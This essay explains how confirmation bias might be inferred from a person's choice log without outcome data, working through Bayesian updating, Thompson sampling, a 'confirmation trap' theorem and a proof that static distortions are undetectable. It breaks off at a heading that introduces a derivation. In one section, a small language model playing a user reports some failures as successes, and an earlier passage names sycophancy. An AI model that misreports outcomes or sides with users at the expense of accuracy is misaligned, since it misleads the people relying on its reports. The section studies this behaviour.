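# Inferring a person's decision biases from their choices, without outcome data

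## The question, the data and the basic model

Inferring a decision bias means working out, from a record of a person's choices, whether their reasoning repeatedly errs in the same direction. The best-known example is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or weight evidence in favour of what one already believes. Psychologists who study such errors usually set the task themselves and know the right answer. The problem is harder for an observer (a researcher, an analyst or an AI assistant) who sees the choices but doesn't know how they turned out or which option was best. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study this harder problem in *From Observation to Intervention* because AI systems that adapt to a user increasingly treat the user's behaviour as an accurate record of their preferences.

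Suppose Nora has two weather apps on her phone. Each morning she opens one, reads whether it will rain, and dresses accordingly. By evening the forecast has proved right or wrong. Over three months, the phone's log shows that she opened app A on 81 of 90 mornings. Perhaps A is the better app for her town. Or perhaps A is mediocre and Nora excuses its failures. When A forecasts a dry day and it rains, she remembers a bit of drizzle and counts the forecast as right. In either case, the log records only the time and which app she opened.

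The word "outcome" can mean either outcome data or ground truth. Outcome data are the results of Nora's own choices, such as a wet Tuesday after app A had promised a dry one. Ground truth is the fact that settles which option was right, here which app gets the weather right more often in her town. A short run of results can mislead about the ground truth, because an app that is right on only 60% of days still gets five days in a row right about one time in thirteen. A weather service that compared both apps over ten years would know which is better without knowing what happened on the mornings when Nora looked. The result that reached Nora can also differ from what she took it to be. Biechy and colleagues use separate symbols for these two in their model and place the bias in the step from one to the other.

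### Five kinds of record

How much an observer can conclude depends on what the record holds besides the choices.

| Record | In Nora's case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | The log of which app she opened each morning | How often she picks each app, and when she switches |
| Choices plus the feedback received | The log, and whether each forecast she read came true | Whether she reacts to a miss as strongly as to a hit |
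| Stated beliefs over time | Her weekly answer to "how often is A right?" | The movement of her belief, with no need to infer it from choices |
| Choices plus changes made by the observer | The log, during a week in which the observer makes A's forecasts wrong | Her response to evidence whose cause the observer knows |
| Choices plus later ground truth | The log, and afterwards a long-run comparison of the apps | Whether she chose the better app, though not why |

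Laboratory studies of learning mostly produce the second kind of record. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, distinguishes two versions of the usual task. In one, people learn only how their chosen option turned out. In the other, they also learn what the rejected option would have paid. Nora's situation matches the first version, since she never reads the forecast she did not open. Even the second kind of record includes the result she received but not how she interpreted it.

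The classic source for stated beliefs is a series of experiments from the 1960s, which Hahn and Harris (2014) describe in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*. Participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and said how sure they were which bag it was. For instance, one bag might hold 60% red and 40% blue chips, and the other 40% red and 60% blue. The design is appealing because the correct answer at each step can be calculated. If both bags are equally likely at the start and the experimenter puts each chip back, a participant should be 60% sure of the mostly red bag after one red chip and about 69% sure after two.

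In the fourth kind of record, the observer intervenes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the observer can turn a success into a failure before it reaches the user, then watch what the user chooses next. Otherwise, the observer sees only the user's choices. This is because a deployed AI system often cannot see how those choices turned out, and giving it the user's own account invites sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.

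### A belief about a success rate

Most of this research measures people against Bayesian updating. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they sum to one. These new probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next piece of evidence.

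The possibilities Nora considers are the values of app A's success rate, θ, from 0 to 1. Her belief is a curve over that range, higher where she finds a value more plausible. A convenient family of curves is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible.

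Suppose Nora starts with the flat curve, Beta(1,1), and A's first forecast comes true. If the success rate is θ, the chance of a success is θ, so she multiplies the curve by θ and gets Beta(2,1), with mean 0.67. The next forecast fails. The chance of a failure is 1−θ, and multiplying by that gives Beta(2,2), with mean 0.50. Nora can therefore apply Bayes' rule by adding one to α for each success and one to β for each failure.

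If she reads that same failure as a success, she adds one to α instead, arrives at Beta(3,1), and believes the success rate is 0.75. Her arithmetic is correct both times and only the input differs, so Biechy and colleagues describe such a person as "updating honestly on distorted experiences." Reading one failure as a success raises the mean by 1/(α+β+1) compared with reading it correctly. That is 0.25 here, but it would be only 0.03 at Beta(20,10), after about thirty mornings with the app. A single misreading therefore matters early on, but later it takes repeated misreadings to keep a belief wrong.

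### Choosing between options

To produce a log of choices, the models need a decision problem and a rule for choosing, as well as beliefs. The usual problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several arms, each with a fixed chance of paying out that she doesn't know. She wants as many successes as possible over a long run of pulls, and she can learn about an arm only by pulling it. So in each round she has to choose between an arm that has done well so far and another that might turn out to be better.

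In the bandit model, Nora's two apps are the two arms. The model doesn't fit her situation exactly, because forecasting is harder in some seasons than in others and she can open both apps. But it keeps the feature that matters for the inference problem, which is that what she learns depends on what she chooses.

Thompson sampling is a rule for playing bandits that goes back to a 1933 proposal for allocating patients in clinical trials. The version for successes and failures in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) runs as follows:

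1. Keep two counts for each arm, its successes S and its failures F, both starting at zero.
2. For each arm, draw one number at random from the distribution Beta(S+1, F+1).
3. Play the arm with the highest number.
4. If the round succeeds, add one to that arm's S; if it fails, add one to its F. Leave the other arms' counts alone.
5. Return to step 2.

The number in step 2 is a plausible success rate for the arm, not a guess at the next result, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. The probability that the player picks an arm therefore equals the probability, given her current beliefs, that the arm is the best one. In their example, a player has tried the first of three arms a thousand times with 600 successes, the second a thousand times with 400, and the third only five times with 2. Thompson sampling then picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The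 second and third arms have similar averages, but the player knows that the second is worse than the first and knows little about the third.

If Nora has never opened B, her belief about it is flat, so the chance that a draw from it falls below some value x is x. The probability that A's draw is higher than B's is therefore the mean of her belief about A. On the morning after the failed forecast, she opens A with probability 0.50 if she read the failure as a failure, and 0.75 if she read it as a success. The distortion therefore affects the choices recorded in the log, even though nobody can see it directly.

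An observer who does not know the results has to average over them. Suppose Nora starts with flat beliefs about both apps, and A is right on 80% of days. If she opens A on the first morning and reads the result correctly, she opens it again with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. The average is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60. She was equally likely to open either app on the first morning, so the log "A, A" has probability 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. Longer logs need more terms of the same kind.

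Thompson sampling is at best an approximation of how people choose. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* fitted Thompson sampling models to people who played a bandit game. The players took the high-value option less often in trials with a longer horizon, where they could still use what they learned. The five steps above do not depend on how many rounds remain, so a person who sensibly stops exploring near the end departs from plain Thompson sampling. An observer who treats every departure from the rule as a bias will mistake this sensible behaviour for one.

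### What counts as a bias

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, define bias as systematic deviations from normative forms of processing, and definitions of this sort are widely accepted. Hahn and Harris would call a bias harmful only if the deviation holds on average, appears across a broad range of situations, and leaves the person worse off, first of all in accuracy. One generous interpretation of a drizzly afternoon meets none of these conditions, though ninety such interpretations might.

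The definition of bias needs a standard that the biased person departs from. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, Thomas Kelly includes truth among these standards, so a person whose evidence misleads her into false beliefs counts as biased. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects this, because people who once believed that the sun circles the earth fitted their belief to their evidence and were mistaken without being biased. The reviewer's standard is more useful for the inference problem. If app A has a lucky spring and Nora comes to trust it, she is wrong about A but has reasoned well. Bias here means a systematic departure from Bayesian updating on the results she actually saw.

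Several things that are not biases leave similar traces in a log. The simplest is noise. Kelly's example is an incompetent basketball referee who calls the same collision differently at random, for both teams. Nora may likewise tap the wrong icon now and then. Noise has no direction, but it can still look like a bias. Hahn and Harris cite work in which random error, added to people's probability judgments, made them look as if they systematically moved their beliefs too little.

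Ignorance can keep a person on a poor option permanently. Russo and colleagues consider a learner who always takes the arm with the highest current average, when the true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the learner starts with the worst arm and succeeds twice. The estimates for the other two arms are still 0.5, from the flat prior, so the learner stays, and the estimate for the worst arm settles at its true value of 0.7. The learner made every update correctly but never tried the other two arms. Under the definition in the essays on the website Read the Sequences, this error is not a bias, because the definition excludes errors that result from information being hard to get or from a lack of computing power.

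A person can repeat a choice out of habit, without any belief behind it. Nora opens A because she opened it yesterday, and she would do so whatever the weather had been. Godara cites earlier work by Katahira on how such repetition can look like confirmation bias when researchers fit a learning model to choices.

A strong prior looks even more like stubbornness. Suppose Nora starts at Beta(40,10), a mean of 0.80, because she used app A for years in the next town. Ten failures in a row, each counted in full, move her to Beta(40,20), and she still expects A to be right two times in three. A newcomer who starts at Beta(2,1) and counts the same failures in full drops to a mean of 0.15.

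Nora may also want something other than the most accurate forecast. Suppose a soaking bothers her ten times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Over 100 days, app A is wrong 25 times, always by predicting rain that does not come, while app B is wrong only 10 times, five of them by missing rain. A then causes her 25 units of annoyance and B causes 55, so she is right to stay with the less accurate app. Hahn and Harris use decision theory to show more generally that when one kind of error is worse than the other, it is rational to lean towards one answer, and doing so works better than being even-handed. "Better" in the definition of ground truth therefore means better for some purpose, and the observer may have the wrong purpose in mind.

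### Observational equivalence and identifiability

Suppose a man hears his doorbell on about three days in ten. Visitors may come on 30% of days and he hears every ring, or they may come on 60% of days and he misses half of them because he is often in the garden. If the days are independent, both explanations give each day a 0.3 chance of a heard bell. They are observationally equivalent, because they give the same probability to every possible diary of the days he heard it. For example, a five-day diary with the bell on the first and fourth days has probability 0.3² × 0.7³, or about 0.03, under either explanation. Keeping the diary for ten years would let him estimate the 0.3 precisely but would not help him work out how often visitors came.

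A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines it. The rate of visits is not identifiable from the diary alone. It becomes identifiable if we add data from a camera at the door, or if we assume that the man never misses a ring. That assumption requires no new data, but it may be false.

Biechy and colleagues' definition for biased users has a similar form. For every unbiased user the model allows, each with some environment and some prior, they take the probability distribution over sequences of choices which that user produces. They do the same for every biased user. Bias is identifiable from actions if, at some length of record, no distribution appears in both collections. This requirement is strict because a single shared distribution violates it, even if most biased users are easy to spot. But it can be met even when two distributions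 are so close that no record of realistic length would separate them.

The verdict also depends on whom the observer counts as unbiased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real choices may reflect habits, risk preferences, strategic behaviour or changing goals, none of which their model contains. Counting any of these as unbiased adds distributions to the unbiased collection, which can create an overlap with the biased collection but cannot remove an existing one.

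## What confirmation bias means in a model of choice

The term "confirmation bias" covers several habits that would affect Nora's log differently. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that some researchers used it for discrediting unwelcome information and others for running tests that could hardly fail. In a model of choice, these habits act at different stages. They can bias what a person looks at, how she interprets the result, or how much weight she later gives it.

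### Search, interpretation and weighting

Nora's search is biased if she consults app A because she already trusts it and rarely looks at B. In a bandit problem, the only way to test an app is to use it, so we can't tell from the log whether she is testing A or just using it. But biased search tends to correct itself if she reads the results accurately. If A is poor, her opinion of it falls as its failures accumulate, and she eventually tries B.

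Biased interpretation removes that correction. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, review an experiment by Darley and Gross in which students watched a video of a nine-year-old girl playing in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Some students then estimated her reading level. The rest first watched a second video, the same for both groups, in which she answered questions with mixed success. Among students who had seen the well-off neighbourhood, the average estimate was 4.29 school grades without the second video and 4.67 with it. Among those who had seen the poor neighbourhood, it was 3.90 without the second video and 3.71 with it. The second video widened a difference that the experimenters had created by varying the neighbourhood.

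People can interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. In an experiment on financial advice, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) found support for models in which people with limited memory do this. The bias also affected how much clients would pay an adviser. In Nora's log, biased interpretation would appear as staying with A through bad weeks, and perhaps as becoming less likely to switch the longer she has used it.

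With biased weighting, Nora knows that the forecast failed but gives the failure less weight. Suppose A is right on half of all days and she adds only 0.5 to β for each failure. Her estimate of A's accuracy settles near 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. It would settle in the same place if she gave failures full weight but misread a third of them as successes, so her long-run choices do little to distinguish the two biases. Biased recall might be easier to spot. If she forgets failures faster than successes, she may leave A after a bad week and gradually return without having learned anything new about it.

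Rabin and Schrag distinguish confirmation bias from ceasing to pay attention. In a study by Bruner and Potter, people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Over half of those who started from a light blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with under a quarter of those who started from a severe blur. An early guess can apparently interfere with the use of better evidence. But a person who stops processing evidence once she is confident may be saving effort sensibly, which Rabin and Schrag consider compatible with Bayesian reasoning, unlike misreading contrary evidence as support.

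### A fixed chance of misreading

Rabin and Schrag built a model of biased interpretation with one extra parameter. A teacher wants to know which of two pupils, Marta or Bart, is smarter, and starts at even odds. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the smarter pupil with probability a, which is more than one half. While the teacher leans towards Marta, he reads every signal for her correctly, but he misreads a signal for Bart as one for Marta with probability q. The reverse holds while he leans towards Bart. He doesn't know he misreads signals, and he applies Bayes' rule to what he thinks he saw.

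If a = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a first signal for Marta moves the teacher's odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so he is 75% sure of her. Suppose the next signal is for Bart. If the teacher reads it correctly, it cancels the first and he returns to 50%. If he misreads it as a signal for Marta, his odds become 9:1 and he is 90% sure of her.

Suppose an observer knows about the bias and learns that the teacher perceived two signals for Marta. The chance that the second perceived signal favours Marta is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 if Marta is smarter, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 if Bart is smarter. The observer should therefore multiply the odds by 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4 for the second signal, not by 3. Her odds that Marta is smarter are then 3 × 1.4 = 4.2:1, or 81%, compared with the teacher's 90%.

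The same bias can also make the teacher underconfident. Suppose he perceives two signals for Bart and then three for Marta. By his count Marta is one ahead, so he is 75% sure of her. But he was already leaning towards Bart when the second signal came, so he may have misread a signal that favoured Marta. Allowing for that, he should be about 87% sure of her. The order of the signals therefore matters to an observer. Rabin and Schrag prove that an observer who knows only how many signals he perceived for each pupil should judge him overconfident.

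More evidence does not always correct the teacher's mistake. While he wrongly favours Bart, he reads the next signal as support for Bart with probability (1 − a) + qa. If that is more than one half, his confidence in the error tends to grow. This happens when q is greater than 1 − 1/(2a), which is one third for a = 0.75. With that value of a, he ends up permanently certain of the wrong pupil about 13% of the time if q = 0.5, but eventually recovers from every mistake if q is below one third.

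Two features of this model do not fit Nora. The teacher receives signals whatever he does, whereas Nora learns only about the app she opens. The model also keeps q the same however sure the teacher becomes. Rabin and Schrag thought it reasonable to expect misreading to increase with confidence, and conjectured that their qualitative results would still hold if it did.

### Static and belief-dependent distortion

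Biechy and colleagues model the misreading in a bandit problem, where a person's choices determine what evidence she sees next. They define two distortions. Under the static one, she reads a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever she believes. She reads outcomes accurately when u = 1 and v = 0. An option with true success rate θ seems to succeed at the rate uθ + v(1 − θ). With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an app that is right on 50% of days seems right on 45%, and one that is right on 20% seems right on 27%.

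A static distortion need not favour the option the person prefers. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, it makes the better of two apps look worse. Her beliefs play no part in the distortion, so it hardly counts as confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues use static distortions for their impossibility theorem because an unbiased person in a world with the altered success rates would have the same experiences.

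Their belief-dependent distortion is the one they call confirmation bias. Let m be the success rate that the person currently expects from the option she has chosen. She reads every success correctly, and her reading of failures meets two conditions:

- She misreads a failure as a success with probability at least γm, where γ is above 0 and at most 1.
- She recognises a failure as a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1.

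The parameter γ sets a minimum amount of misreading at every level of confidence. C and p control how quickly the chance of reading a failure correctly shrinks near certainty, where it falls towards zero faster than 1 − m does. Biechy and colleagues' simulations use the smallest distortion that meets both conditions, so the person misreads a failure with probability γm or 1 − C(1 − m)^p, whichever is larger. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and p = 2, she misreads 75% of failures when she expects a success rate of 0.5, and 96% when she expects 0.8.

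### Confirmation bias or optimism?

Suppose Nora thinks poorly of app B, and her belief about its accuracy is Beta(2,8), with a mean of 0.2. She opens it and the forecast comes true. A person with confirmation bias in the everyday sense would call that luck, but in this model she records the success correctly and her estimate rises to 0.27. If the forecast instead fails, as she expected, then with the same parameters she has a 36% chance of reading the failure as a success, even though the failure supports her low opinion of B.

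| What happens | Rabin and Schrag's misreading | Belief-dependent distortion |
|---|---|---|
| An option she thinks good succeeds | Reads it correctly | Reads it correctly |
| An option she thinks good fails | Misreads it with probability q | Misreads it more often the surer she is |
| An option she thinks poor succeeds | Misreads it with probability q | Reads it correctly |
| An option she thinks poor fails | Reads it correctly | Sometimes misreads it as a success |

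The belief-dependent distortion is better described as optimism about the chosen option that grows with confidence. Biechy and colleagues treat a result as disconfirming when it falls below the expected rate. Every failure does so if that rate is above zero, so even the failure of an option the person expects to fail counts as disconfirming.

The two descriptions coincide when people mostly choose options they think are good, as a Thompson sampler does after enough experience. They differ when a person explores or hears about an option she turned down. Someone defending her choice would play down the rejected app's success, while someone who is merely optimistic would accept it. Experiments that show people the rejected option's outcome can distinguish the two, and researchers usually analyse them with learning-rate models, which let good and bad news move an estimate by different amounts.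 The theorem that follows concerns someone who discounts the failures of an option she increasingly favours, so the objection applies to the name more than to the result.

### The confirmation trap

The usual measure of performance in a bandit problem is regret, the expected number of successes a person loses by not always choosing the best option. For an unbiased Thompson sampler, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, because she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Biechy and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail under belief-dependent distortion. With positive probability, the person chooses a poor option in the first round and perceives a success, then keeps choosing that option and perceiving a success in every later round. They call this the confirmation trap.

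Nora could escape from app A if she perceived a failure, or if Thompson sampling drew a higher number for B than for A. She can stay trapped because both events become rare fast enough.

Suppose A is right on 50% of days and B on 80%. Nora's belief about A starts at Beta(1,1) and her belief about B at Beta(1,2), and her distortion has C = 1 and p = 2. After n mornings on which A seemed right, her belief about A is Beta(n+1, 1), which has mean 1 − 1/(n+2). On the next morning with A, she perceives a failure only if the forecast fails and she admits it, which has probability 0.5 × 1/(n+2)². That is 12.5% on the first morning and about 0.3% on the eleventh. The sum of these probabilities over all mornings is finite, so she has a positive chance, about 72%, of never perceiving a failure.

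Her draws for A meanwhile move closer to 1, so B needs a higher and higher draw to win. B's draws come from Beta(1,2), so the chance that one falls within a distance d of 1 is d². Averaged over her draws for A, the chance that she leaves A is 2/((n+2)(n+3)), which is one third on the first morning and 1.3% on the eleventh. If A always seems right, the chance that she never leaves is exactly one third. Multiplying this by the chance that A always seems right gives Nora about a 24% chance of opening A every morning for the rest of her life and never noticing a failure. In that case, she loses on average at least seven correct forecasts in every hundred mornings, however long she continues.

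The theorem requires the β parameter of every competing option to exceed 1, because the chance of leaving falls roughly as 1/n^β. If Nora's belief about B is flat (β = 1), a nearly perfect B remains plausible enough that her chance of leaving, 1/(n+2), shrinks to zero too slowly. Even if A always seems right, her chance of staying for N mornings is only 1/(N+1), so she is certain to try B eventually.

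A person who starts with flat beliefs meets this condition once she has perceived one failure from each competitor, because each perceived failure adds one to β. The argument then applies from that morning on.

For the trap to work, the share of failures Nora misreads has to grow with her confidence. If she misread half of A's failures at every level of confidence, her estimate would settle near 0.75, and B would always have some fixed chance of a higher draw. The condition p > 1 makes perceived failures rare enough for the trap to work. In the proof, the parameter γ only ensures that early failures are not certain to end the run.

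### The simulated cost

In the main simulation, Biechy and colleagues gave a biased and an unbiased agent the same four options, with success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. By round 1,000, the biased agent had 17 times the unbiased agent's regret. It was losing about 0.3 successes per round, as much as if it had chosen the 0.5 option every time.

Both agents started with Beta(2,1) for the 0.5 option and Beta(1,3) for each of the others, so they expected 0.67 from a mediocre option and 0.25 from the best one. The bias in this simulation was severe, since at an expectation of 0.67 the biased agent misreads 89% of failures from the first round. The unbiased agent overcame the same poor prior, so the difference between them is due to the distortion. But the figure of 17 depends on how strong the distortion is and how poor the prior is. It also depends on the number of rounds, since the biased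 agent's regret grows in proportion to that number and the unbiased agent's grows only logarithmically.

A second simulation checked the predicted probability of the trap. With two options, success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, and a competitor whose β was 5, the predicted probability was 79.0%. The trap occurred in 78.7% of 20,000 runs, with a margin of 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the calculation is right but, as Biechy and colleagues acknowledge, no evidence about people, because the simulated agents follow the theorem's assumptions by design.

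### A language model as the synthetic user

Biechy and colleagues also looked for the distortion in Qwen3-4B, a small language model they had not built to have it, by asking the model to play the user. They induced nine levels of confidence in an option, from 0.05 to 0.95, either by narrating the option's track record or by stating directly how good it was. They then gave the model an outcome and recorded whether it reported a success, with 240 trials at each level.

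The model reported every real success correctly. When it had read a track record, it also reported some failures as successes, more often when its induced confidence was higher. This rate peaked at 35%, at a confidence of 0.83. Biechy and colleagues fitted their distortion to the data, obtained γ = 0.15, C = 36 and p = 1.17, and concluded that the results agreed closely with their definition.

The fitted values do not reproduce the peak. At a confidence of 0.83, γm is 0.15 × 0.83, or about 12%. The other term, 1 − 36 × 0.17^1.17, is far below zero, so it has no effect. The fitted curve therefore predicts about a third of the misreporting that occurred at that confidence.

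Biechy and colleagues do not say whether the fit pools the two ways of inducing confidence. If the model misreported few failures after a direct statement, pooling could explain the low curve. The curve would then be an average of two different behaviours and would describe neither well.

The part of the definition that produces the trap has even less support. With the fitted values, C and p start to matter only above a confidence of about 0.96, but the highest level tested was 0.95, so the trials provide almost no evidence about misreading near certainty. The little evidence they do provide weighs against this part of the definition, which requires the misreading rate to approach 100% as confidence approaches 1. The rate peaked at a confidence of 0.83 and was no higher at 0.95.

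The test supports a weaker claim than "close agreement" with the definition. A language model given a favourable track record sometimes reports failures as successes, more often at high confidence than at low, and does not make the opposite error. It is unclear why. The model may be continuing the pattern of a story full of successes rather than misperceiving a result.

### When confirming evidence is the best evidence

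A preference for seeking confirming evidence is harder to fault than a bias in interpreting evidence. In Wason's classic demonstration of this preference, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Many guess "increasing by two" and test it on triples like 6, 8, 10. The real rule is "any increasing numbers", so these triples always fit and never expose the mistake.

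Klayman and Ha call this a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects the answer to be yes. They show that it works unusually badly in Wason's task. Suppose 10% of stars have planets, and an astronomer's hypothesis picks out 10% of stars, half of them correctly. She has a 50% chance of finding her hypothesis wrong if she checks a star she expects to have planets, but under 6% if she checks one she expects to have none. More generally, positive tests find errors more often when the thing sought is uncommon and the hypothesis covers roughly the right number of cases. For Nora, opening A is a positive test of the belief that A is reliable, and it is the only way she can catch A being wrong, though it cannot show that B is better.

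Choosing a source that shares one's view can also be rational. Suppose Nora is 80% sure that A is the better app and can read one of two reviewers. The first leans towards A, recommending it 95% of the time if A is better and 50% of the time if B is. The second leans towards B, recommending A 50% of the time if A is better and 5% of the time if B is. If the second reviewer recommends B, Nora should still be 68% sure of A, so his advice never changes her choice and she is wrong 20% of the time. If the first reviewer recommends B, she should switch, because he rarely recommends B when A is better. Following him reduces her chance of error to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%.

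In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this. A person must decide between two hypotheses and can choose her evidence from a continuous range of sources. The source that minimises her expected error is neutral when she is undecided and moves closer to her favoured hypothesis as she becomes surer. If she repeats this choice with each new piece of evidence, her error falls exponentially and she needs to remember only the latest result.

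These stronger results rest on unusual assumptions. Brody and colleagues represent observations with the mathematics of quantum probability, in which the order of two observations can change the conclusion and the two may have no joint probability distribution. Newspapers and weather apps may not behave like that. Part of the benefit comes from being able to choose between sources, because the comparison is with someone who must keep using one. Which source is best also depends on the person's aim. In one example, the source that reduces error most provides only about half as much information as the alternative. Brody and colleagues also assume that every source is honest, and they warn that a deceptive source could exploit the same preference.

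Ignoring some evidence can also be sensible, though it can bias beliefs. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models people who can keep track of only a few levels of belief. On average, they do better if they disregard weak evidence and respond only to strong evidence. But for some false theories, the evidence in favor is rare and striking, while the evidence against is common and weak. A nurse who remembers a busy maternity ward under a full moon, and disregards the many ordinary nights, is left only with evidence that the full moon matters. In Compte's model, people who understand how the evidence was filtered are not misled.

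Testing a favoured option, reading a like-minded source and dismissing weak evidence need not be biases. All three can be compatible with Bayesian updating if the person allows for how she came by her evidence. Rabin and Schrag argue that positive tests likewise involve no bias if people realise how little an easy question teaches them, but they suspect that people don't fully realise this.

It can be reasonable to use a prior belief to interpret an ambiguous result. In Rabin and Schrag's example, a teacher marking an unclear exam answer may reasonably let his opinion of the pupil guide the mark. But if he then treats the mark as fresh evidence of her ability, he counts his opinion twice. Nora makes the same mistake if she counts A's forecast as correct on a drizzly afternoon because she trusts A, and then trusts A more because it was right again. Her log records only that she opened A the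 next morning, as it would if the forecast had been correct.

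## Biased and unbiased people who choose alike

Nora's log looks the same whether A's forecast came true or she only thought it did. Biechy and colleagues formalize this observation for one kind of distortion. They prove that a biased person and an unbiased person in a different environment produce every possible log with the same probability, so no analysis of their choices can tell the two apart, however long the logs are.

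### The theorem

The theorem compares two people who choose repeatedly among the same number of options, each with a fixed success rate. It has four premises:

- The biased person's distortion is static, with fixed chances u and v of reading a success and a failure, respectively, as a success.
- The observer does not know the options' success rates.
- Both people start with the same prior and use the same choice rule, which in the paper is Thompson sampling.
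- The observer sees only choices, without the results or what the person made of them.

The biased person therefore sees an option with true success rate θ as succeeding at the effective rate uθ + v(1 − θ), which equals v + (u − v)θ. This effective rate is v for an option that never succeeds and u for one that always succeeds. The distortion multiplies the difference between any two options' success rates by u − v.

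In Biechy and colleagues' example, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so the effective rate is 0.15 + 0.6θ. The biased person has four options with true success rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35, but she perceives these rates as 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. Her unbiased counterpart has four options whose true rates equal those perceived rates. According to the theorem, the two people's choices follow the same probability distribution.

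The third option is the best in both environments, so both people eventually settle on it. The biased person misjudges how good her options are but still identifies the best one. If v is larger than u, the order reverses, and she settles on her worst option while the unbiased person settles on the best option in a different set.

### Why the logs match

The proof follows each person's perceived history, which is the list of her choices and what she took each result to be. The observer never sees this list, but it determines what she believes and therefore how likely she is to choose each option next. The proof then goes round by round:

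1. Before the first round, both histories are empty and both people hold the same prior, so they are equally likely to choose any given option.
2. Suppose that after some number of rounds, every possible perceived history is as likely for one person as for the other. Take any one of these histories. Two people who have it started from the same prior and updated on the same perceived results, so they hold the same beliefs and have the same chance of choosing each option next.
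3. Suppose they both choose the second option. The unbiased person's option succeeds with probability 0.45, and she reads the result correctly. The biased person's option succeeds with probability 0.50, but she perceives a success with probability 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.15, which is also 0.45.
4. Every perceived history that is one round longer is therefore also equally likely for both people, and the argument repeats from step 2.

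The probability of a log of choices is the sum of the probabilities of all the perceived histories that contain those choices. Since each perceived history has the same probability for the biased person as for the unbiased one, each log does too.

Suppose Nora has flat beliefs about two apps, and A is right on 50% of days. With the same distortion, she perceives a success on 45% of the mornings when she opens A. The log "A, A" then has probability 0.5 × (0.45 × 2/3 + 0.55 × 1/3), or about 0.24. It has the same probability for an unbiased person with the same flat beliefs whose app A is right on 45% of days.

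The argument in step 2 works for any choice rule that depends only on the perceived history, as long as both people use it, so the theorem does not require Thompson sampling. Step 3 does require the distortion to be static. Otherwise, the biased person's chance of perceiving a success would change with her beliefs, while the unbiased person's would stay at 0.45.

Because the perceived histories match, the proof also shows that the two people's beliefs follow the same distribution, which the theorem does not state. Even if an observer asked Nora every week how often A is right, or how each forecast had turned out, the observer could not detect a static distortion without some independent knowledge of the results.

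### Why more data does not help

In most statistical problems, a large enough sample eventually shows which explanation is true, because each observation is, on average, slightly more probable under the true explanation than under the false one, and these small differences add up. Here each choice is equally probable under both explanations, so an observer who starts out 50% sure that Nora is biased is still 50% sure after 90 mornings, or any larger number.

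As with the doorbell diary, a longer log only gives a more precise estimate of how good the options seem to the person.

Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated choices. They trained two standard classifiers to tell the biased agents from their unbiased counterparts, using 10,000 logs from each kind of agent, and also estimated the accuracy of the best possible rule. All three accuracies were about 0.500, the same as random guessing, at every log length from 25 to 800 rounds.

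They then tried six combinations of options and distortion, with logs of 500 rounds. One had six options, one reversed the order of the options, and one had u = v = 0.5, which makes perceived results pure noise. The trained classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.495 to 0.503.

A separate test compared summary statistics of the logs, such as how often the agents chose each option. Biased and unbiased agents differed significantly at the 5% level in two of the six combinations, but neither difference remained significant after correction for running six tests. Two or more such results would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which would be mild evidence against the claim if it rested on the simulations. Because the theorem has a proof, chance is the most likely explanation.

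Biechy and colleagues also gave the logs to Qwen3-4B, the small language model they had used as a synthetic user, and asked it to classify each agent. Its accuracy was between 0.488 and 0.507. No observer could have done better, so the result is not evidence of a weakness in the model, and it does not show whether the model would detect a bias that left some trace in the choices.

These scores depend on the comparison Biechy and colleagues constructed, in which each biased agent had an unbiased counterpart with success rates calculated to match. If biased and unbiased people had the same options, their choices could differ. In the reversed case, for instance, the biased people would settle on the worst option and the unbiased people on the best. The theorem establishes that an unbiased explanation always exists, but that explanation may not be plausible.

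In the same simulations, an observer who also saw the true results soon became nearly certain which agent was which. This task was easier than detecting a bias in general, because the observer only had to tell two candidate environments apart, which it could do by counting successes.

### When misreading follows belief

The theorem does not cover confirmation bias as Biechy and colleagues define it, because in their definition, the more confident a person is, the more failures she misreads. They say it is still an open question whether choices alone can identify a distortion that depends on beliefs in this way. One of their headings, "Bias is invisible", is therefore broader than what they prove.

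A simple example shows what the answer may depend on. The derivation uses standard results but is not taken from Biechy and colleagues or any other published source.

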